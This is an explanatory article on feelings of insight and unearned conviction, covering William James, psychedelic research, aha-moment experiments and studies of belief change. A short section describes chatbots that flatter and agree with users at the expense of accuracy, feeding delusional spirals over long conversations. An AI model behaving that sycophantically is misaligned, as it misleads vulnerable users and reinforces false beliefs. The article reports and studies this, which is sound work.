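# Feelings of profound insight from chatbots, and what makes the resulting beliefs last

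## What is a feeling of insight, and when is a conviction unearned?

An insight experience, or aha moment, is a sudden feeling of having understood something, accompanied by pleasure and certainty. Most are small, such as seeing how a crossword clue works, but a few are large enough to change what a person believes about the nature of reality. Psychedelic drugs are the best-studied source of these larger ones. Since 2025, journalists and clinicians have described a seemingly similar experience in people who talk at length with AI chatbots and come away certain, on very little evidence, that they have made a great discovery or found a hidden truth.

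### William James and the noetic quality

William James (1902), in Lectures XVI and XVII of *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, proposed four marks of a mystical state. The first is ineffability, which means that the person cannot put the experience into words. The second is noetic quality, which means that the state resembles a feeling but seems to the person to be knowledge, an insight into how things really are. James counted any state with both of these marks as mystical. He added that such states rarely last more than an hour or two, and that people tend to feel passive in them, as if something had taken hold of their will. States with noetic quality also carry "a curious sense of authority for after-time", meaning that the person continues to defer to the experience after it ends.

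James thought of this as a common experience. He ranked mystical states, and at the lowest level he put one that nearly everyone knows, when a saying they have heard all their life suddenly seems to show its full meaning. His example was Martin Luther, who heard a fellow monk repeat the line of the Creed about the forgiveness of sins and felt "born anew". Luther presumably knew the words already, but they now seemed to mean more.

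James placed the effects of alcohol, ether and nitrous oxide (laughing gas) higher up the ladder. He had inhaled nitrous oxide himself some twenty years earlier, and under the gas he seemed to see all the logical relations of things at once. He became convinced that Hegel's philosophy, which he had just been attacking in print, was true, and that every opposition dissolves into a higher unity. While this lasted, he wrote down or dictated sheet after sheet of phrases, including "What's mistake but a kind of take?" Once sober, he judged them meaningless and went back to rejecting Hegel's method.

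In his 1902 lectures, James reported that when the words left over from a nitrous oxide trance turn out to be nonsense, "the sense of a profound meaning having been there persists". He knew more than one person who still took the trance for a genuine revelation. His own vision of reconciled opposites had not held up when he examined it, but he still felt some of its force two decades later and admitted, "I cannot wholly escape from its authority."

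James held that a well-developed mystical state is rightly authoritative for the person who has it, but that nobody else has a duty to believe it. He argued that it has this authority because it presents facts as directly as the senses do, and ordinary beliefs rest on the senses. One of his reasons for exempting others was that the mystical feeling "has no specific intellectual content whatever of its own" and has accompanied philosophies that contradict one another. He also found that people with paranoid delusions feel the same enormous importance in small events. He concluded that outsiders should have whatever comes from this region of the mind "sifted and tested" against the rest of experience.

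The two halves of this verdict are hard to reconcile. If the same feeling can accompany rival theologies and a paranoid delusion, then the person who has it seems to need to test the resulting belief at least as much as bystanders do. James is probably right, as a matter of psychology, that nobody can argue a mystic out of a revelation, but that is a weak reason to think the mystic is entitled to believe it.

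### Classic psychedelics and how researchers measure the experience

Nitrous oxide is an anaesthetic, but most modern research concerns a different family of drugs, the classic psychedelics. Their name combines the Greek for "mind" and "manifesting", according to *Psychedelics and Consciousness* (Yaden, Johnson and colleagues, 2021). *Psychedelic iatrogenic structural dissociation* (2025) lists the best-known members: psilocybin, from *Psilocybe* mushrooms; LSD, which chemists first made in 1938; DMT, the main active ingredient of the Amazonian brew ayahuasca; and mescaline, from the peyote and San Pedro cacti. They all act mainly by activating the 2A receptor for serotonin, a brain chemical. The review *Sex-dependent effects of psychedelics* (2026) reports that blocking this receptor, or removing its gene in laboratory animals, greatly weakens the drugs' effects on perception and mood. The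 effects end at a fairly predictable time. *Psychedelic Therapies for Comorbid Major Depressive Disorder and Chronic Pain* (2026) gives four to six hours for a psilocybin capsule, eight to twelve hours for LSD, and 20 to 30 minutes for DMT injected into a vein.

Nobody can observe a noetic feeling from outside, so researchers ask people to rate it. They usually use the Mystical Experience Questionnaire, which derives from a list of features that the philosopher Walter Stace compiled in 1960. Participants score each of its 30 items from 0 ("none; not at all") to 5 ("extreme"). One item is "Gain of insightful knowledge experienced at an intuitive level". Another, in Psychology Tools' *Revised Mystical Experience Questionnaire (MEQ-30)*, begins "Certainty of encounter with ultimate reality". The items fall into four groups: mystical feelings (which include the noetic ones), positive mood, transcendence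 of time and space, and ineffability.

Barrett, Johnson and Griffiths (2015), in *Validation of the revised Mystical Experience Questionnaire in experimental sessions with psilocybin*, pooled ratings from 184 people who had taken a moderate to high dose of psilocybin in one of five laboratory experiments. Of these, 94 had a "complete mystical experience", defined as scoring at least 60% of the maximum on each of the questionnaire's four groups of questions. Three to eight weeks later, participants rated how meaningful and how spiritually significant the session had been. People with higher questionnaire totals gave higher ratings, even after the researchers allowed for how strong the drug had felt. This gives some support to James's "authority for after-time", although the later ratings measured how important the experience was to people, not what they had come to believe.

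A high score on the questionnaire shows that someone felt certain, not that they were right. In *Reconciling Mystical Experiences with Naturalistic Psychedelic Science*, the philosopher and psychologist Jylkkä (2021) argues that experiencing the insight that all is one does not show that all is in fact one. Jylkkä also accepts the critics' worry that the wording of the items can steer how participants interpret their experiences. Researchers validated the questionnaire almost entirely on people who had taken psychedelics. *Autonomic indicators of self-transcendence* (2026) reports that when one team tried it on people whose mystical experiences involved no drug, the four groups of items did not fit the answers adequately. A chatbot user's score might therefore not mean what the same score means after psilocybin.

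### Chatbots and sycophancy

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It builds a reply one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on all the text the model has in front of it. That text includes the developer's instructions, everything the user has written in the conversation so far, and the chatbot's own earlier replies, up to a limit on length. Suppose a user has spent forty messages calling an idea a breakthrough, and the chatbot has answered in kind. All of that goes into the forty-first reply, and it makes another enthusiastic reply more likely. The same question in a fresh conversation may get a much cooler answer. (Some chatbots also carry notes about the user from one conversation to the next, so a fresh conversation is not always entirely fresh.)

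Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) traces this largely to a stage of training in which people rate the model's replies and developers adjust the model towards the highly rated ones. Raters tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe, whether or not the answers are accurate, so the adjustment rewards agreement as well as quality. The paper proposes that sycophancy makes a chatbot different from a social media feed, because the user's messages shape the replies turn by turn and the replies shape the user's beliefs. A delusional spiral occurs when a false belief and the chatbot's support for it strengthen each other in this way over a long exchange.

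### Two questions about any belief

Discussions of revelations from drugs or conversations tend to conflate whether the resulting belief is true with whether the person's confidence in it matches their evidence.

Having good grounds for a conviction is different from being right. Suppose two commuters, Anna and Ben, are both certain on Monday morning that the 8:40 train will run. Anna has checked the live departure board, while Ben woke up with a strong feeling that the day would go well. The train comes, so both were right, but only Anna had good grounds for being so sure. On Tuesday they are certain again for the same reasons, but a signal fails just after Anna checks the board, and the train doesn't come. Both were wrong, though Anna's certainty was still reasonable.

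| | Confidence matches the evidence | Confidence exceeds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The belief is true | Anna on Monday | Ben on Monday |
| The belief is false | Anna on Tuesday | Ben on Tuesday |

Unearned conviction is confidence well above what the person's evidence supports, whether or not the belief is true. Ben has it on both days. It comes in degrees. If Ben had only thought the train was fairly likely to come, as trains on that line usually do, his evidence would have been good enough. Monday is arguably the more harmful day, since the train's arrival gives him a reason to trust his morning feelings next time.

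Asking whether a conviction was earned, separately from whether it is true, is most useful when nobody can settle whether it is true. For example, some people come out of a psychedelic session believing in panpsychism, the view that mind is a basic feature of all matter. Jylkkä argues that panpsychism can be formulated in a way that fits with natural science, and that researchers should treat such insights as philosophical intuitions that may be true or false rather than explain them away as brain events. That seems fair. But Yaden and colleagues argue that psychedelics are at present unlikely to help explain why conscious experience exists at all, though they may change what people believe about it. If that is right, someone who enters a session doubtful about panpsychism and leaves certain of it has gained a lot of confidence but little or no evidence, so the conviction would be unearned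 even if panpsychism were true.

One objection, a version of which James had already made, is that the feeling of insight may itself be evidence. People do not normally check every step of their own thinking, and a sense that something has clicked may be a reasonable guide to whether it has. Psychologists have measured how reliable this feeling is in the laboratory. Even a fairly reliable feeling would justify only as much confidence as its record supports, and people having a revelation are usually more confident than that. In *Knowing and being known*, the psychiatrist Fischman (2022) notes that the phrase "realer than real" often accompanies beliefs that seem like illusions to an outside observer.

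### Mistakes, overvalued ideas and delusions

"Unearned conviction" is not a psychiatric term, and most people who have it are mentally healthy. Psychiatrists distinguish between beliefs mainly by how a person responds to contrary evidence. A retired engineer might believe he has designed a wheel that will turn forever without fuel, but he would be wrong, because friction would stop it.

If he drops the idea when a friend shows him where he left out friction, he just had a strong mistaken belief. If he concedes he might be wrong, yet spends his savings on prototypes, talks about little else and falls out with everyone who doubts him, psychiatrists would call that an overvalued idea, an unreasonable belief that dominates someone's life even though they can still admit some doubt. If every prototype fails and he takes each failure as proof that oil companies tampered with the bearings, no result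 could count against the belief, and a clinician would start to consider delusion.

The two main diagnostic manuals define delusion in nearly the same way. As Au Yeung and colleagues report it, the American DSM-5-TR describes fixed beliefs that are "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The World Health Organization's ICD-11 also describes fixed beliefs that persist against the evidence, and adds that they "are not culturally normative", which excludes the shared faith of a religious community. Neither definition depends on how strange the belief is or how the person came to hold it, so a sudden revelation that the person is still willing to test is not a delusion.

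The reported chatbot cases cover this whole range. "AI psychosis" is the popular name for them, but it is not a recognised diagnosis and fits only the severe end. Most published cases do involve delusions, but hallucinations are rarely reported. Au Yeung and colleagues caution that this evidence consists of press reports, individual case reports and early observational data, and dramatic cases are the most likely to reach a journalist or a medical journal. They use the broader term "LLM-associated psychological destabilisation" for everything from mild shifts in a person's biases to overt psychiatric illness. They write that most cases begin with innocuous everyday use and drift gradually. A person may therefore move from an ordinary mistake to an overvalued idea and then to a delusion, with no clear point at which one became the next.

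A psychedelic changes what feels true for a few hours by acting on receptors in the brain, and the drug itself contains no argument for any particular belief. A chatbot cannot act on those receptors directly. It produces words, often in the form of reasons, and can do so over days or weeks if the user keeps writing. Can a long conversation change how certain someone feels, as a drug can?

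## How well does a feeling of insight track the truth?

Psychologists have mostly tested feelings of insight on small puzzles, because puzzles have known answers and researchers can count how often the feeling accompanies a correct one. In a typical word problem, people see "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" and look for one word that goes with all three (the answer is "cheese"). They then report whether the solution came to them suddenly or they found it by trying one word after another.

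### Puzzles with one right answer

Sudden solutions to such puzzles are right more often than worked-out ones. Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016) found this in four experiments with word problems, anagrams, picture puzzles and degraded images, reported in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*. Big Think's *‘A-ha!’ Moments vs. Analysis* gives the success rates as 93.7% for insight and 78.3% for analysis, with 15 seconds allowed per problem. The experiments could easily have found the opposite. Salvi points out in Drexel University's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right* that history is full of insights that worked, but people may not report the ones that failed.

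Salvi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what people do when they run out of time. People who test candidates one by one usually have a half-checked guess they may submit, while people waiting for an insight have either the whole answer or nothing, so they tend to leave a blank. Consistent with this, the ratio of wrong answers to blanks was higher for analysis than for insight. If this explanation is right, part of insight's advantage depends on the deadline and might shrink when people can take as long as they like to check their work.

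Ellis, Robison and Brewer (2021), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, also found that insight answers were right more often than analytic ones, among 459 students who worked on three kinds of puzzle. But they note that some earlier work had found analysis more accurate. The size of the advantage also varies a lot between experiments. Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau (2022), in *Insight with stumpers*, cite a collection of studies with effects ranging from moderate to very large, though the researchers who collected them did not find the advantage in their own work on visuo-spatial puzzles.

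### The Eureka heuristic

In *Insight and the selection of ideas*, Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues (2023) propose that people use the aha feeling as a mental shortcut, or heuristic, to decide quickly which of their ideas to trust. They call this the Eureka heuristic.

The theory starts from the fact that people often cannot tell where an idea came from. Someone might give up on a problem, then think of the answer while washing the dishes, with no steps to go back over. According to the theory, their brain has unconsciously compared the new idea with what they already know, and the strength of the feeling of insight reflects how well the two fit. The feeling draws their attention to the idea and makes them confident enough to act on it. Hunger similarly guides people to eat without their having to know anything about nutrition.

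*Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited* describes the heuristic as having two parts: the aha moment alerts a person that a solution may exist, and the person then decides what to do about it, which could include checking it. Relying on the heuristic therefore need not mean accepting every idea that feels like an insight.

Some of the evidence for the theory comes from a study in which participants squeezed a device that measured their grip strength each time they had an aha moment. They unintentionally squeezed harder during more intense insights, and the harder they squeezed, the more likely they were to be right. So the strength of the feeling, as well as its presence, helped predict whether they were right.

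If the theory is correct, however, the feeling tracks how well an idea fits what the person already believes, and only indirectly whether it is true. When a fluent English speaker solves an anagram, an answer that fits their beliefs is almost always right, because almost everything they believe about English spelling is correct. Someone with mistaken background beliefs could have equally strong insights that lead them further from the truth. *Insight and the selection of ideas* says misinformation and psychoactive drugs could make the heuristic fail.

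The accuracy results do not show that anyone relies on the feeling of insight, which might accompany correct answers without affecting what people believe. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* (2016) found that feelings of insight predicted correct answers across several types of problem, but its data could not separate the effect of the feeling from the effect of how people had solved the problem. To find out whether the feeling changes what people believe, researchers had to produce it in a setting where it had nothing to do with the belief.

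### Aha moments that make unrelated claims seem true

In a 2020 experiment, people read claims such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals" and unscrambled the odd word. They rated a claim as more likely to be true if they had solved its anagram, especially if solving it gave them an aha moment. This happened with both true and false claims, even though unscrambling "lithium" provides no evidence about how light the metal is. In this error, called insight misattribution, someone takes an aha moment caused by one thing as a sign that an unrelated idea is true.

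Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, tried the same thing with beliefs that are hard to prove or disprove. They wrote 15 claims about the world, each of which depended on its last word. A participant might see "Free will is a powerful ____" with the letters "oinliusl" underneath, and had 15 seconds to find the word. The next page showed the completed claim, "Free will is a powerful illusion", whether or not the participant had solved the anagram. Participants rated the claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), and only then reported whether they had had an aha moment. A control group rated the same claims without any anagrams.

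The researchers recruited 1,500 people to match the US population, and then another 1,500 to check the result. In both samples, people gave higher ratings to the claims that came with an aha moment.

| | Rating with an aha moment | Rating without one | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 7.21 | 6.35 | 0.23 |
| Replication | 7.34 | 6.52 | 0.25 |
| Second experiment, no delay | 7.54 | 6.60 | 0.23 |
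| Second experiment, ten-second delay | 6.20 | 6.02 | 0.03 |

The effect size d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small. The aha moment raised ratings by less than one point on a 12-point scale. Since the midpoint of the scale is 6.5, the average participant in the first sample went from very slightly doubting the claims to very slightly believing them.

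Among claims whose anagrams people had solved, Laukkonen and colleagues found higher ratings for those that came with an aha moment (7.28 against 6.29 in the first sample). The people who saw anagrams also rated the claims higher on average than the control group did, though a scrambled word presumably makes a sentence harder to read. Both results count against the explanation that solving an anagram makes a sentence feel easier to process and people mistake this ease for truth.

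The second experiment, with 1,564 new participants, tested whether the timing of the aha moment mattered. Some people solved the anagram while looking at the unfinished claim, as before. Others solved the anagram on its own, waited ten seconds, and then saw the whole claim. In this delay group, an aha moment had almost no effect (last row of the table).

The experiment shows that the idea and the feeling of insight need to coincide, but not what happens once an idea has started to feel true. People in the delay group never saw the claim during their aha moment, so their results don't show that waiting ten seconds would dispel a false insight. The difference between the two groups was also less clear among solved anagrams, where it was not statistically significant.

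The exclusions also make the comparison with the control group less trustworthy. The researchers dropped everyone who solved all or none of the anagrams, or who had an aha moment on all or none of them. Someone who never has an aha moment can't provide a comparison between claims with and without one, but these rules could only remove people who had seen anagrams. In the first sample they removed 247 of them and left 443, so more than a third of that group is missing. In the second experiment, hints evened out the difficulty, so the groups were more similar in size, and claims with anagrams again got higher ratings (6.94 against 5.98 after a delay). But many people were excluded there too, and the group sizes listed in the paper add up to 559, not the 676 people reported as analysed.

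Researchers cannot assign aha moments at random. People reported them after rating the claim, so some may have inferred that they had an insight because the claim seemed true. Laukkonen and colleagues checked for this and found that the most believable claims produced as many aha moments as the least believable ones, so such inferences are unlikely to fully explain the link between aha moments and truth ratings.

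Aha moments have a similar effect on memory judgments. In *The role of revelation in the revelation effect in episodic recognition* (Peynircioğlu, Wong and Tatz, 2026), students studied a list of words and then said whether test words had been on it. When the test word appeared as an anagram, students said yes 72% of the time if solving it brought an aha moment and 49% if it did not. In a second experiment, the anagram was of a different word, which the students knew had not been on the list. An aha moment still made them more likely to say yes to the test word that followed (65% against 56%).

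The aha moment made these students readier to say they recognised a word, whether or not it had been listed. In the first experiment, they correctly recognised 81% of the listed words after an aha moment, compared with 68% when the words appeared unscrambled, but they also wrongly "recognised" 56% of the new words, compared with 35%. Their ability to tell listed words from new ones did not measurably change. Here too, students reported the aha moment after making their judgement, and Peynircioğlu and colleagues accept that the judgement might have influenced the reported aha moment instead.

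Laukkonen and colleagues ask how much stronger the effect might be when the insight is about the belief itself. They mention QAnon, a conspiracy theory whose followers piece together vague clues for themselves, and John Nash, the mathematician and Nobel laureate, who once believed that aliens were recruiting him to save the world. Nash later explained that his ideas about supernatural beings "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did". His account fits the Eureka heuristic well, but his experience was very different from solving an anagram in an experiment. A revelation brings a far stronger feeling than solving "oinliusl", but people also have more reasons to resist a belief that would change their lives than to resist raising a rating by one point. We cannot tell from the experiments which of these matters more.

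### Experiments that produce false insights

In the anagram studies, people mostly had a correct insight about a word and carried the feeling over to something else. An aha moment can also come with an idea that is itself wrong, which is called a false insight. In *What about False Insights?*, Danek and Wiley (2017) asked 70 people to work out how 37 magic tricks were done. Some of the wrong explanations came with an aha moment, and the experience included pleasure, suddenness and certainty whether the explanation was right or wrong.

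In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) deliberately induced false insights. They had 150 students study lists of ten related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling". The students then tried to solve four anagrams. One was a trap that looked like a scrambled "gardener", which would have fitted the list, but actually spelled "endanger". Students had a false insight on 37% of these trap anagrams, compared with 7% to 9% of the others.

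A second experiment separated the effects of the word list and the anagram's appearance. When people had studied a related list and the anagram looked like the tempting word, they had false insights on 24% of the traps. With the related list but randomly scrambled letters, the figure was 12%, and without the related list it was 7% to 9% however the letters looked. False insights were therefore most common when people had both an expectation and something that seemed to match it. The Eureka heuristic would predict this, because the wrong answer felt like an insight when it fitted what the students had in mind.

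False insights felt slightly weaker than true ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated their false insights at 5.81 on average and their correct ones at 6.12. In the second experiment, the averages were 5.43 and 6.06. This gives some support to the heuristic in general, but ratings within each category varied by around two points, so someone who rates an insight at 6 has almost no way of telling from the feeling alone whether it is true.

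People can sometimes catch a wrong idea by checking it. In *Where Does Eureka Come From?* (Ammalainen and Moroshkina, 2022), people worked on anagrams while pictures flashed for about a sixtieth of a second, too briefly for most of them to identify. One anagram was LACDEN, which spells "candle" but also contains the letters of "dance". A picture that hinted at the shorter word made people more likely to think of that word and less likely to solve the anagram. But they rarely submitted it, probably because they could see that it left a letter over. The feeling of insight may make a wrong answer harder to correct once people have committed to it. *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* reports that aha ratings were higher when people marked their own wrong answers as correct after seeing the right one.

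### Why it matters whether an idea can be checked

The quality of a plot for a novel is harder to check than the solution to an anagram. McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026), in *The Aha! Glow*, asked whether insight is a worse guide in creative work like this. They went back to a study in which 53 professional writers and 45 professional physicists had described their most creative idea each evening for two weeks, said whether it came as an aha moment, and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. Six months later, the participants saw their ideas again and rated each one a second time.

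| | Rating that evening | Rating six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, aha ideas | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, other ideas | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, aha ideas | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, other ideas | 3.16 | 3.80 |

Only the writers' aha ideas lost value. The writers first rated them more than a point above their other ideas, but after six months the gap had shrunk to about a quarter of a point. The physicists' gap shrank much less, from 0.82 to 0.65. McGuinness and colleagues call the writers' early overestimate the "aha glow".

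Only the participants judged the ideas, so a physicist's higher rating does not mean that the idea turned out to be right. The writers' aha ideas also started with by far the highest ratings, and unusually high ratings tend to fall when people rate the same idea again, whether or not it came with a feeling of insight. Writers and physicists differ in many other ways too. The writers were about 15 years older on average, and 37 of the 45 physicists were men.

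A laboratory study in the same paper avoided some of these problems by giving both kinds of task to the same 100 people. They solved word problems like the one about cheese and thought up creative uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. After every answer, they rated how strong their feeling of insight was. The word problems had known answers, and two independent judges scored the creative uses.

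Within each person's answers, the strength of the insight tracked success on the word problems fairly closely, with an average correlation of 0.59 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). For the creative uses, the correlation with the judges' scores was only 0.16, though the researchers had predicted no relationship at all. Each extra point of insight, on a ten-point scale, went with a rise of 0.27 in a person's own creativity rating but only 0.08 in the judges'. People who generally had stronger insights thought their ideas were more creative, but the judges did not.

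The likely reason is that people can check the answer to a word problem themselves. Anyone who knows the phrases "cottage cheese", "Swiss cheese" and "cheesecake" can test "cheese" against them almost instantly, perhaps before the feeling of insight arrives. A clever use for a brick has no such test, so a person has to judge it mostly by the pleasure of having the idea. Some of the gap may come from the method, since two judges' opinions about creativity are a noisier measure than a list of right answers. But the writers and physicists differed in the same direction, which makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to scoring.

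Physicists probably also get better feedback over a career. An idea that felt right may fail a calculation days later, and after enough such checks a physicist might learn which feelings of insight to trust. McGuinness and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain why experts who have strong feelings of insight still check them. Grimmer and colleagues recount that the mathematician Yitang Zhang said of his breakthrough on prime numbers, "I immediately realized that it would work", and then spent months proving it.

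So even when the ideas in a field can be checked, a particular person may not be able to check them. A new theory of gravity has to fit a great many measurements, which someone who has never studied physics does not know. Their aha moment can only reflect how well the theory fits what they do know, such as popular accounts and everyday analogies. In this respect they are probably closer to the writers than to the physicists. A belief such as "everything is mind" is harder still to check, because even experts do not agree on what would count against it.

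### How much confidence an aha moment earns

The anagram data allow a rough calculation of how much an aha moment should change someone's mind. In the first sample of Laukkonen and colleagues, people solved 37% of the anagrams and had an aha moment on 36%. The paper gives 23% for anagrams solved with an aha moment and 14% for those solved without one. These add up to 37%, so they must be shares of all trials. That leaves 13% of trials with an aha moment but no correct solution, and 50% with neither.

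| Share of all trials | Solved | Not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aha moment | 23% | 13% | 36% |
| No aha moment | 14% | 50% | 64% |
| Total | 37% | 63% | 100% |

People had an aha moment on 23 out of every 37 solved trials, or 62%, and on 13 out of every 63 unsolved trials, or 21%. An aha moment was therefore about three times as likely when they had the right answer as when they did not. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio, and it is a measure of how strong a piece of evidence is. To use it, one takes the odds that an idea was right before the evidence came in and multiplies them by the ratio:

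odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

For an anagram, the odds of a correct answer were 37 to 63 beforehand. Multiplying them by three gives about 111 to 63, or a 64% chance of being right, which is a good reason to write the answer down.

Suppose a man with no training in physics wakes up with a new theory of gravity and a powerful sense that it is correct. Ideas like this very rarely work out, so say that one in a thousand does. The aha moment triples his odds of being right from 1 to 999 to 3 to 999, a probability of about 0.3%, so he is still almost certainly wrong.

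The factor of three is an estimate. The replication sample gives about 2.3, which would leave the man with a chance of 0.23%. The ratio could also be higher, because people who ran out of time saw the answer on the next page, and some of the aha moments on unsolved trials may have come from being shown the right word. If half of them did, the ratio would be about six and the man's chance would be 0.6%. He would need a ratio of 999 to reach even odds, far above any in these experiments. Insight answers were right 93.7% of the time, but analytic answers to the same puzzles were right 78.3% of the time, so going from analysis to insight improved the odds of being right by a factor of about four.

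A factor of three is probably also too high for the man, because it comes from a task in which people know all the words. The feeling seems to be a weaker guide for ideas that someone cannot check. If something else caused the feeling, as with the claims about free will, the ratio is one and the feeling is no evidence that his idea is true.

If he has had many insights that all point the same way, he can multiply the odds for each one only if they are independent, meaning that an error behind one would not also produce the others. Seven independent insights that each tripled the odds would multiply them by about 2,200 and give him a nearly 70% chance of being right. But if the feeling of insight reflects fit with existing beliefs, his insights will often not be independent. Once he has accepted one wrong assumption about gravity, every later idea that agrees with it can also feel like an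 insight, and the seventh may add almost no evidence to the first.

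## Do psychedelics change what people believe about reality?

An aha moment from an anagram made people only slightly more inclined to believe a claim. A psychedelic revelation might change beliefs much more. Most research on this concerns physicalism, the view that reality is entirely physical and that the mind is something the brain does. Non-physicalist beliefs, such as belief in other realms or in mind as a basic feature of all things, reject this view. Studies have found anything from large-scale conversion to no change at all, and much of the disagreement comes from whom researchers asked, when, and about which beliefs.

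### People who remember changing their minds

The largest changes come from an online survey that a team based mainly at Johns Hopkins University published in 2022. Its advertisements invited people who attributed changes in their beliefs to a psychedelic experience. The 2,374 people in the final sample each picked the experience that had changed their beliefs most. They then rated 45 statements as they would have before the experience, as they would have shortly after it, and as they saw things at the time of the survey.

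The share who called themselves believers (in God, a higher power or an "ultimate reality") rose from 29% before the experience to 59% after, and the share of non-believers fell from 36% to 13%. Agreement that the universe is conscious rose from 33% to 80%. Belief that black cats or broken mirrors bring bad luck did not rise, so respondents were not simply agreeing with every odd claim. The experiences had taken place 8.4 years earlier on average, and people's ratings of their current beliefs were almost the same as their ratings of what they had believed shortly afterwards.

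People gave all three sets of ratings in one sitting, which weakens this evidence of lasting change because recall bias could produce both the large jump and the apparent stability. Someone who now believes that the universe is conscious, and who sees a mushroom trip as the turning point, may remember having been more sceptical than they were, which would exaggerate the jump. People also tend to assume that they have believed for years what they believe today, which would make their beliefs since the trip look more stable than they were.

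The advertisement created a second problem, selection. Suppose that 50 out of every 1,000 psychedelic users change their view of reality. A survey that invites people whose beliefs changed will mostly recruit from those 50, so it will find dramatic changes even if everyone remembers perfectly. It can show which beliefs changed in those people, but not how often psychedelic users change their beliefs.

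Other striking figures have the same weaknesses. *Navigating groundlessness* cites a retrospective survey in which half of the atheists who had taken DMT said they were no longer atheists. *Learning from boundlessness* (2026) reports that 74 people, 82% of those who described their psychedelic experiences, said their understanding of reality had changed. But the most common change, at 29%, was a sense of nature as more alive and communicative. Only 9% described moving away from a strictly physicalist view, and 6% became more agnostic.

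### Asking before the ceremony as well as after

Researchers can avoid recall bias by asking people what they believe before they take the drug. Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, recruited people planning to attend a psychedelic ceremony, such as an ayahuasca retreat, or another guided session. Participants answered a questionnaire a week beforehand and again four weeks and six months afterwards. Answers to nine of its 13 statements about reality were correlated, and the researchers combined them into a single score for non-physicalist belief. For example, agreeing that people can visit a realm beyond the physical world raised the score, and agreeing that the mind has "an entirely material explanation" lowered it.

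The belief questionnaire was completed by 866 people, but the test statistics imply that the before-and-after comparisons included only 122. Among those 122, scores moved away from physicalism by d = 0.33 at four weeks and d = 0.46 at six months. The shifts were larger among the 53 who had never taken a psychedelic before (0.53 and 0.73). Fatalism also rose, but in the sample as a whole the increase had faded by six months.

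Timmermann and colleagues also grouped people by the position they had endorsed most strongly at the start. After the ceremony, more than half of the committed materialists had moved to a different group, mostly to dualism (the view that mind and matter are separate) or to no clear preference. This is weaker evidence that the ceremony changed their beliefs than it seems, because extreme answers, like the writers' high first ratings of their aha ideas, tend to be followed by more moderate ones, with or without a drug. This tendency may also explain why 37% of the committed dualists moved to a mixed position, but it doesn't explain why the average for the whole sample moved.

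This part of the study had no group that went without the psychedelic, so the drug is only one of several possible causes. People at a retreat can spend several days with others who talk about spirits and other realms, and beliefs shifted more among participants who felt most emotionally in tune with their group. People who sign up for a ceremony may also already be moving toward a more spiritual outlook. Timmermann and colleagues did not record participants' religion or prior interest in such questions, and they accept that the sample may have been unusually open to this kind of change. The 122 who kept answering for six months may have been even more open.

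People who had taken psychedelics more often scored higher on non-physicalist belief before the ceremony, but this is weak support for the idea that psychedelics change beliefs. The correlation was only 0.22, so past use accounted for about 5% of the differences between people, and the same correlation would also appear if spiritually minded people were more drawn to psychedelics in the first place.

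### What the depression trial adds

Researchers have to assign a psychedelic at random to separate its effects from differences among the people who choose to take it. Timmermann and colleagues added some of their belief questions to a randomized trial for major depression, in which 30 patients received two 25 mg doses of psilocybin and 29 received six weeks of escitalopram, a common antidepressant. The escitalopram group also took two 1 mg doses of psilocybin as a control. After six weeks, the psilocybin group had moved away from physicalism (d = 0.45), while the escitalopram group had not changed significantly (d = 0.2).

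Showing that the groups differ requires a direct test of whether one changed more than the other; a significant change in only one group is not enough. That test gave a one-tailed p-value of 0.041. A one-tailed test counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted, which halves the p-value. The ordinary two-tailed value would be about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-tailed test is defensible when earlier results point clearly in one direction, as Timmermann and colleagues could argue theirs did, but this is still weak evidence for a causal claim. The trial also used only five of the belief statements, none of them about panpsychism.

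Random assignment does not control for expectancy, the tendency of people to experience or report what they expect a treatment to do. Researchers usually control for it by blinding, or keeping patients and staff from knowing who received what. Blinding is very hard with psychedelics, since a patient who sees the walls move for an hour can tell it was not the 1 mg dose. If patients had heard that psilocybin opens people's minds to a spiritual reality, those who realised they had taken a larger dose might have given more spiritual answers six weeks later. The therapists probably also knew, and could have encouraged this without meaning to.

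It is hard to say how much of the result comes from expectancy. *Catalyst for change*, a systematic review, reports a comparison of psilocybin with escitalopram. Patients' expectations before treatment were related to some of the personality changes in the escitalopram group, but to none of the outcomes examined in the psilocybin group. This is mild evidence against a simple expectancy explanation, though it concerns personality rather than beliefs about reality.

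### A study that did not mention belief

The psychiatrist who led the 2022 survey later ran a study designed to avoid its main faults. For *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status* (2024), Nayak, White and colleagues recruited people who already planned to take psilocybin outside a laboratory. The advertisements described a study of dosage, mindset and setting, and did not mention beliefs. Participants rated statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree) before the session, then two to four weeks and two to three months after it.

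Some of the statements were about metaphysics. Others measured mind perception, the tendency to attribute conscious experience to things such as animals, plants and rocks. The table gives the average ratings.

| Statement (shortened) | Before | 2–4 weeks | 2–3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality is purely physical (materialism) | −1.07 | −1.13 | −1.05 |
| All material things derive from mind (idealism) | −0.39 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
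| Mind and the physical are separate (dualism) | −0.56 | −0.49 | −0.67 |
| Everything had to happen as it did (determinism) | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
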